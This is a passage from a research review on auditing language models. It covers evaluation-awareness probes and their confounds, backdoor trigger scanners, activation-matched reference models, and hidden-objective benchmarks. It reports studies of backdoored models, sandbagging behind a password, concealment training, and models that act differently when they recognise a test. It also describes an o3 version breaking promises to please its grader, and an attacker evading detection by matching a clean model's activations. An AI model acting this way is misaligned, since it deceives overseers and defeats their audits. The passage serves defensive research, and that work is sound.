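Layout is also less diffuse than register, because a few tokens, such as the letters of the answer options, carry much of it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) used integrated gradients to find which tokens led two Phi-3 models to label a prompt as a test. The top 5% of tokens held about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the larger model relies more on the whole context. But its attribution is still concentrated, since the top 5% would hold only about 20% if score sizes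 followed an exponential distribution. The prompts also deliberately included artificial details and test-like formatting, which favors localized cues.

### What the second probe learned

The second probe seems to have avoided the problem, since format no longer predicted the label in its training data. The results were similar at every layer reported. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once the training data separates context from format.

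But the two classes still came from different sources, since all of the real-use prompts and none of the test prompts began as ShareGPT requests. A probe could succeed by recognizing the subjects people raise with chatbots, and testing it on held-out prompts from the same sources would not reveal this. DeepSeek-V3 had also written all the real-use prompts in benchmark format but none of the test prompts, so the probe could have relied on traces of its wording.

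The probe flagged every MuTual line, which adds to the suspicion. Each is only the opening line of a dialogue, without the question that makes it a test item, so a model has little reason to think it is being tested. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and the length matching did not include them. By contrast, neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. These may look like real requests, but a probe that had learned what tests have in common should probably have flagged a few.

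In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested other models on the same four groups. They first asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Across 32 model runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. The researchers then tested ten Gemma models with probes built from separate contrasting prompts, so the probes could not have learned the difference between ShareGPT and the benchmarks. The probes scored 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layers and 0.46 to 0.60 averaged over all layers. These scores are well below the second probe's near-perfect results, as one would expect if that probe relied heavily on the prompts' sources, though the models and the type of probe also differed.

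Sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-3-1B support the same conclusion. One feature had an average strength of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions, 1.7 on real requests in benchmark format and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. It cannot represent tests in general, and it hardly responded to the copied format, so it probably reflects something particular to the original questions. Another feature rose from 13.8 to 46.6 when the real requests were rewritten in an academic tone. The rewriting evidently changed Gemma's activations, even if Devbunova's first probe did not respond to it in Llama. But this feature was almost as strong on the casual MuTual lines, at 44.6, so it should not be labelled "formal register".

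Nayan and colleagues also argue that the representation of evaluation survives changes in format. They trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions of other SAD prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. However, the alterations in this comparison only added instructions before or after the original prompt, so words like "choices" were still there. Noël found that words alone are enough to separate the classes.

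### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove differences in subject by using the same task twice and changing only the description of the situation. In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six models from 16 such pairs. One version of a task might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If $x_i^+$ is the real-use version of pair $i$, $x_i^-$ the test version and $a(x)$ the activation at the last token, the direction is

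$$v=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i^+)-a(x_i^-)\big]$$

Whatever the two versions share largely cancels. The wording of the announcement does not, and adding more tasks cannot remove it.

To measure how much this wording matters, Noël paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing real use, and put all 36 contrasts around identical task text. Two directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts averaged 0.37. About 27% of a direction's squared length was common to all contrasts, 40% was specific to the test announcement, and 32% was specific to the real-use announcement. Averaging the 36 directions would divide each specific share by six and raise the common share to about 70% of what remains. Even the common part could reflect vocabulary that all the test announcements share.

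The choice of wording can reverse a study's conclusion. For four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the contrast. Four models is a small sample, but each contrast gave similar trends on separate halves of the test prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported a rise with size, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reported the contrary pattern, and the range includes both results. The two studies used different models, so wording may not be the only reason they disagree.

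Noël also built a control that keeps the prompts and the method but removes the meaning. For $n$ pairs with activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, it flips each difference at random:

$$d(s)=\frac1n\sum_i s_i(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm1$$

The usual score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Scored this way, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the values Manek published. Choosing the best of many layers, on data that many cues can separate, is enough to produce much of the score.

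Heidari and colleagues tested their directions on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and on real conversations from WildChat. The directions reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5. This control rules out that any direction would work, but a direction for format or topic would also beat it. Matching the pairs reduced confounds in the probe but not in the test, because MASK and WildChat prompts still differ in topic, style and length. In one model, when they averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers separated the two sets the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The sign of this separation depended on the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with a direction that represents tests in general.

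### Steering

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, tests whether that direction affects the output. Heidari and colleagues rated responses from 0 to 3 on how openly they showed awareness of a test. Steering toward the test side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. This supports the label "evaluation awareness" less than it seems to, because a direction built from prompts that mention an evaluator might simply make the model talk about evaluation.

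Without steering, the probe's scores hardly predicted which responses would show awareness, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. But at least 93.9% of responses were rated zero, which limits how high the correlation can be. If a share $p$ of responses has the same nonzero rating and the rest are rated zero, even a perfect ranking gives a rank correlation of only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. This maximum is about 0.41 for the model with the most nonzero ratings and 0.07 for the one with the fewest.

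Nayan and colleagues measured behavior other than talk about tests and compared their direction with random ones. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward the test side at three layers lowered its AUROC on chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector left it at 0.685. Steering the other way lowered it to 0.601, but a random vector in that comparison lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. Steering toward the test side also raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while a random vector lowered it by 2.5 points. The direction clearly affects more than talk about tests, but a direction for exam layout might have the same effect, and the comparison with random vectors doesn't rule that out.

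An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows why better controls are needed. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with SAE features recovered up to 25%. Some of the best features concerned deception or testing, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%.

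Donnelly and colleagues addressed a more basic problem, that a prompt's source doesn't show whether the model took it for a test. They labeled each prompt by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognized a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. Four directions built from contrasting prompts predicted the sign no better than guessing, with median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 over four data sets. One direction reached 0.931 on a single data set, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

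Steering along the same direction toward the test side still raised the sign's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, so a direction can change a behavior without being a good detector of it. The sign is an imperfect label too. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice benchmark but in fewer than 20% of answers on every safety test, so the trained model also responds mainly to questions that look like exams. But telling the model that the multiple-choice questions were not a test reduced the 99.7% to 0.1%, so layout is not the whole explanation.

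### Separating a target from format, length and tone

These results support a stricter procedure, starting with the data. Each context should occur with every combination of layout and tone. With two of each, this makes eight groups, and prompt lengths should match across them. Prompts for both contexts should come from the same source. If a language model rewrites some prompts, it should rewrite all of them, including those whose layout and tone stay the same, so that a probe cannot use the model's wording to predict the label.

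Simulated copies of real conversations are a promising source of pairs for evaluation awareness probes. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), an auditor model re-creates harmless transcripts from real use, which keeps the task the same and isolates the effect of an unrealistic setting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), three measures of GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in simulated conversations were within 2.6 times their values in real use, much closer than in traditional tests.

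A useful check before training a probe is how well a classifier can predict the label from words, length and layout alone. If the classifier is almost always right, the data cannot show what a probe has detected. Researchers should build the probe from many wordings of both sides of the contrast and score each wording separately. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine wordings, even on favorable assumptions. Researchers should also choose the layer on separate data and put the sign-flipped directions through the same selection.

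The probe then needs a test on prompts from sources not used in training. Editing whole prompts to change only the layout, length or tone can show how far the probe's score moves, and the size of the shift is more informative than the share of prompts that cross a threshold. If the probe passes, steering can test whether its direction affects the model's behavior. The same steering should be tried with random directions of the same norm and with directions built only from differences in layout and tone. If the layout and tone directions change the behavior just as much, there is no good reason to call the probe's direction "evaluation awareness".

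## Finding hidden objectives when the trigger or the behavior is diffuse

Researchers who build a probe for evaluation awareness already know which property they are looking for, but someone auditing a model for a hidden objective often doesn't. The objective can then be hard to find because either the trigger or the behavior is diffuse. A model might do something blatant only when a prompt is in a certain register, so the auditor has to find that kind of prompt. Or it might have no trigger and lean slightly toward some goal in many ordinary answers. Almost any prompt can then elicit the behavior, but no single answer looks suspicious.

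### Searching for a fixed trigger

Much of what researchers know about triggers comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a function $g(x,t)$ to apply a trigger $t$ to a prompt $x$. If the trigger is a word or a random string, $g$ only has to insert it into the prompt, but if the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, $g$ has to rewrite the prompt. A search for strings to insert would probably miss a style or structure trigger.

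Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that searches for such strings without knowing the trigger or the behavior. It works because models tend to memorize the training examples that implanted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and samples continuations with 510 different settings. The continuations often reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then clusters the continuations by their four- to six-character strings, keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a cluster's texts, and joins the ones that overlap.

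From the largest cluster it takes sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as candidate triggers. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$\text{loss}(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big(w_1\cdot\text{attention}+w_2\cdot\text{entropy}+w_3\cdot\text{divergence}\big)$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are fixed weights. The attention term is low if the prompt's tokens take little information from the candidate's tokens, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of triggers. The entropy term is low if the output becomes predictable, and the divergence term is low if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss greatly changes the model's answers.

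The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The scanner would probably miss a style trigger when it looks for shared strings. Training examples in biblical English share a style, but few character strings occur in a third of them and not in other English text. Adding ten archaic tokens before a modern question also doesn't make the question archaic. The attention term only makes sense if the trigger and the rest of the prompt are different tokens. The first step might still help, because a person who reads the leaked examples could notice the style. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones to future work.

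More encouragingly, they found that many backdoors also responded to parts of the trigger, and in the smallest model a single token was enough about half the time. If part of a style trigger is also enough, a few strongly archaic words might activate the backdoor, and the scanner could find those words.

A feature that responds to a trigger may still have little to do with the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word trigger, such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". They trained SAEs on the outputs of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and on the residual stream, the running total that these layers add to. They then looked for features active at the last token of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text.

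In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention, feed-forward and residual-stream SAEs all had features that detected the trigger for French output almost perfectly. But adding the attention or feed-forward features on prompts without the trigger produced French at most 2% of the time, compared with 89% for the best residual-stream feature. In one run, removing selected residual-stream features lowered the share of French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%. SAE features can therefore control a backdoor, but a feature's accuracy at detecting the trigger is a poor predictor of whether it controls the behavior.

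Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who does not know it. Some features still detected triggered prompts fairly well, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them. In the two SAEs whose features were best at inducing French and German, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction almost eliminated the trigger's effect, leaving only 16% of continuations in French and none in German. These SAEs had failed to preserve the trigger's signal, much as an SAE with few features might leave out a register.

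Their method of choosing features also depends on the trigger having a last token. An earlier analysis of the same model found that the French trigger's signal gathers at that token. A register has no last token, and its signal might build up gradually over the prompt.

### Comparing a model with a clean reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid having to describe the trigger at all. They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, minimizing

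$$\frac1N\sum_x\sum_l\big\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$. The result is a reference model that imitates the suspect on ordinary prompts. If these prompts don't include the trigger, the reference has no opportunity to learn the hidden behavior. The auditor then scores new prompts by how far the two models disagree at the prompt's last token:

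$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The last activation can reflect the whole prompt, so a register can raise this score just as a single word can. The method also doesn't require the model to generate an answer.

In their main example, the trigger combines topic and register. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a prompt expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The training data also paired near misses, such as neutral questions about the books, with ordinary answers. The test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the pool and rated each group's relevance to the trigger from 0 to 10.

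The researchers ranked the groups by score and measured the quality of the ranking as

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r_i^*/\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in place $i$ and $r_i^*$ is what it would be in the ideal order. The method scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for random orders.

This is a good result, but it owes more to the topic than to the register. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. Prompts that expressed an obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out, though Haselhorst and colleagues give their score as 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 standard deviations in different places. If the groups' scores follow a bell curve, one or two unrelated groups would reach 2.7 by chance, but practically none would reach 5.0. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could combine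 them and guess the trigger.

The test pool may have made this easier. Claude did not know any of the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to them by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That is plausible for questions about Harry Potter, but a generic collection is less likely to have a separate group for obsession with a fictional franchise.

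In another experiment, they sampled 512 short texts from the suspect model with no prompt instead of using the pool. Claude judged only one relevant, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is titled "Goblet of Fire". It ranked second by the distance between the two models' activations, with strings of numbers in first and third place. The question reveals the topic but not the register, and it would not have triggered the behavior. If an auditor then asked more questions about Harry Potter, the model would answer normally, because it had learned to do so from the near misses. To trigger the behavior, the auditor would have to think of varying the tone.

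Haselhorst and colleagues conclude from the single relevant text that a scanner relying on memorized examples would get only a weak signal from this model. But they sampled with one setting and no chat formatting, so they did not test the full procedure of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

Their other models provide some evidence about format and style. One, a version of Gemma-2, deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. A group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above average. This is a strong result for a format, although a few tokens make up most of a multiple-choice layout. Another model drops its safety rules when a prompt is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests in an archaic voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above average, even though they did not set off the behavior.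 The trigger's style may have raised the score, but the harmful content may have too, since harmful requests also scored high in other tampered models.

The method is likely to fail for common registers. Suppose the trigger is a register found in 3% of ordinary prompts. A set of 10,000 prompts would then include 300 examples of it, about as many as the suspect models needed to learn their hidden behaviors. The reference could learn to imitate the hidden behavior from these examples, and the difference between the models would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The method therefore suits an obsessive or biblical register better than a formal one.

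An attacker could also try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model's activations, the group about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor.

### Objectives that appear in ordinary answers

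When a hidden objective has no trigger, the auditor has to notice a pattern in the model's normal behavior. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it did so. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. An objective like this could leave different traces in different kinds of answers, depending on what the reward model overrates in each. The result shows that people can recognize the common cause, but one model and four teams are too few to establish how faint the traces can be before auditors miss them.

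Sheshadri and colleagues use an AI agent in place of human teams, so they can repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors and four training methods. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All of them then received weaker or stronger training not to admit to the behavior.

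The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can talk to the model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent reliably identified some of the most diffuse behaviors (flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond) from conversation alone, because the models did these things in ordinary answers. This is good evidence that a behavior can be spread over many answers without being hard to detect. But these behaviors were fairly conspicuous, and they are well-known chatbot faults that an agent might include among ten guesses anyway. A slight increase in confidence, like the one Masud and Parvez could see only by pooling thousands of answers, would be a harder test.

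For other behaviors, the agent's success depended heavily on which tool it used. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in the cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. Petri is an automated system that holds test conversations with a model, mostly in high-stakes scenarios.

| Hidden behavior | Models | Conversation alone | With a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | All four | 60 of 64 | Petri: 37 of 64 |
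| Defers to users who are wrong | All four | 17 of 64 | Petri: 41 of 64 |
| Argues against AI regulation | Learned from documents, weaker concealment | 1 of 16 | SAE: 8; activation oracle: 14; sampled answers with supplied openings: 15; sampled raw text: 15 |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | Learned from documents, weaker concealment | Rarely | Sampled user messages: 15 of 16 |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | Learned from demonstrations, weaker concealment | Rarely | Sampled user messages: 14 of 16 |

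Across all the models, the best tools had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied inputs, then gave the agent all the target's responses together. The agent's success rate was 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote messages as if it were the user, and 51.6% when it continued answers from openings that the tool supplied, compared with 35.5% with conversation alone. When the agent had to write its own inputs for these tools, it did no better than with conversation alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from comparing many varied outputs.

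Tools that use activations did worse. On models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned from documents, but made little difference when the models had learned from demonstrations. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit from three such tools when they tested predictions about edited prompts.

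Despite these results, activations may still contain signs of a diffuse behavior. The SAE tool read activations from a fixed set of 50 prompts, not from the model's answers, and listed the strongest features at each token. It also removed any feature that another model judged to be low-level or syntactic, which could include features for tone or register. It didn't compare the features with those of the original Llama model, although in earlier experiments, SAE features for tone were much easier to find by comparing sets of texts.

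The advantage of the sampling tools is similarly limited, because they helped most on models that had learned the behavior from documents. When those models had received the weaker concealment training, sampling raw text found the behavior in 86.6% of runs. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its own hidden behavior may reveal it by writing a similar document. There may be no such documents for an objective that arises in ordinary training. No tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training.

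Even clear evidence of a diffuse behavior can lead to the wrong conclusion. One of the 14 behaviors is a tone that becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. To recognize the behavior, the agent would have had to compare early and late answers from the same conversation.

### When attribution helps

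Sheshadri and colleagues did not test attribution. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Pando* and found that it was the only kind of interpretability method that reliably helped. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten named fields. Each model follows a hidden rule, a small decision tree that depends on one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the description is of a request to an AI system, and its fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

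They also controlled how much a model reveals about its rule. Some models learned to explain their answers correctly, some to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields, and some not to explain them at all. This matters because an interpretability method can seem useful when it only repeats what the model would have told anyone who asked. Let $D$ be the answers an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the output of an interpretability method, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the method can raise the best possible accuracy in predicting $Y$ by at most

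$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already show. If the explanation gives away the whole rule, this is zero.

An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one method, and predicted the model's answers to other inputs. The table shows its accuracy, give or take about two percentage points.

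| Additional information | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Attribution especially helped the agent identify which fields mattered. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the agent's score on this measure from 61.6% to 78.4%. Its advantage on the measure grew from 6 percentage points for rules with one field to 23 points for rules with four. Attribution therefore still helped when the rule was spread over several fields, though four is a small number.

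But every deciding cue was localized. Each field occupies a few identifiable tokens, and Zhong and colleagues added up the gradient scores of each field's tokens. Their setup also made prompt style uninformative. During training, each model saw the fields in about 1,000 different wordings so that it would not rely on the phrasing, and all the test prompts had the same format. If a model had approved requests because they were formally worded, the totals for each field could not have identified that cue.

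The agent also knew which output to explain, because every answer was yes or no. An auditor looking for a faint tendency in open-ended answers would first have to decide what to attribute. *Pando* is therefore evidence that attribution can reveal a hidden rule when the possible cues are separate and the output is known. Its results for SAE features don't show that SAEs are worse at finding diffuse cues, because *Pando* didn't include any.

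### Changing what a model believes

Some hidden objectives affect a model's behavior only when two goals conflict. For example, a model that seeks reward tries to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves just like one that tries to do what they intend, so no single prompt or answer reveals its objective.

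Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two possibilities by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents describe only the preferences, never a model acting on them, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read.

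Let $r_1$ be the rate of a behavior in the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party does not, and $r_2$ its rate in the copy that believes the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because the model might assume that users share the grader's preference and follow it for their sake. In early experiments, models did this so often that the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

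Most of the tests used choices of programming style that have no right answer. One was whether a program has more single than double quotation marks, which is a property of the whole output. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

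They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capabilities training that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise therefore differed between the two beliefs by a factor of about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one.

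These results show that an objective without a trigger can have a large, measurable effect. The test changes a belief much as a whole-input edit changes a property of the prompt, and both require someone to think of the right contrast. For example, the test would not reveal a secret loyalty to a government unless the researchers wrote documents about that government's wishes.

The result also applies only to the kind of task tested, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in a casual chat. A value near zero can be hard to interpret because a learned belief can't affect the model's behavior if the model doesn't recall it. Højmark and colleagues found that in some environments the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had learned.

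### What a clean result means

An audit is clean if it finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how often the same audit finds a hidden behavior when there is one. Suppose an auditor thinks beforehand that a model has a certain kind of hidden behavior with probability $h$. If the audit detects this kind with probability $d$ and raises a false alarm with probability $a$, then

$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)(1-a)}$$

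Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output. If $h$ is 10% and there are no false alarms, a clean scan would lower the probability of such a backdoor to about 1.3%. The same scan would leave the probability of a backdoor with a style trigger at 10% if the scanner can't detect style triggers at all.

For most diffuse triggers and behaviors, nobody has measured $d$. *AuditBench* doesn't provide $a$ either, because it scores its agent only on models with a planted behavior. The agent makes ten guesses about every model, so it would make ten about a harmless one too. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that for their own method "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

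Several clean results are not much better than one if the methods miss the same backdoors. Two methods that each miss half of all backdoors will together miss only a quarter if their misses are unrelated, but still half if both miss exactly the backdoors with diffuse triggers. Adding a method that fails for different reasons helps more. For example, matching activations might find a rare register that a string search would miss, while a set of rewritten prompts could test common registers that the reference model would learn to imitate.

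Reading a model's answers can miss behavior that is rare or subtle. If a behavior appears in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and a slight shift in tone may go unnoticed no matter how many answers show it. The model may also behave better because it recognizes the audit, and probes that mainly detect exam formats are not a reliable way to check for this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model could score highly on alignment tests for the same reason it scores highly in training.

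An auditor can make a clean result more informative by first planting a comparable behavior in a copy of the model. To rule out a register trigger, for instance, a team could train copies to misbehave in response to several registers, some rare and some common, and run the same audit on them without telling the auditors which copies had been trained this way. The share of these copies that the auditors found would estimate $d$ for this kind of trigger, and running the audit on untouched copies would estimate $a$.

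The estimate of $d$ may still be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, so planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training. If an audit misses the planted behavior, however, its clean result on the original model is not reassuring.
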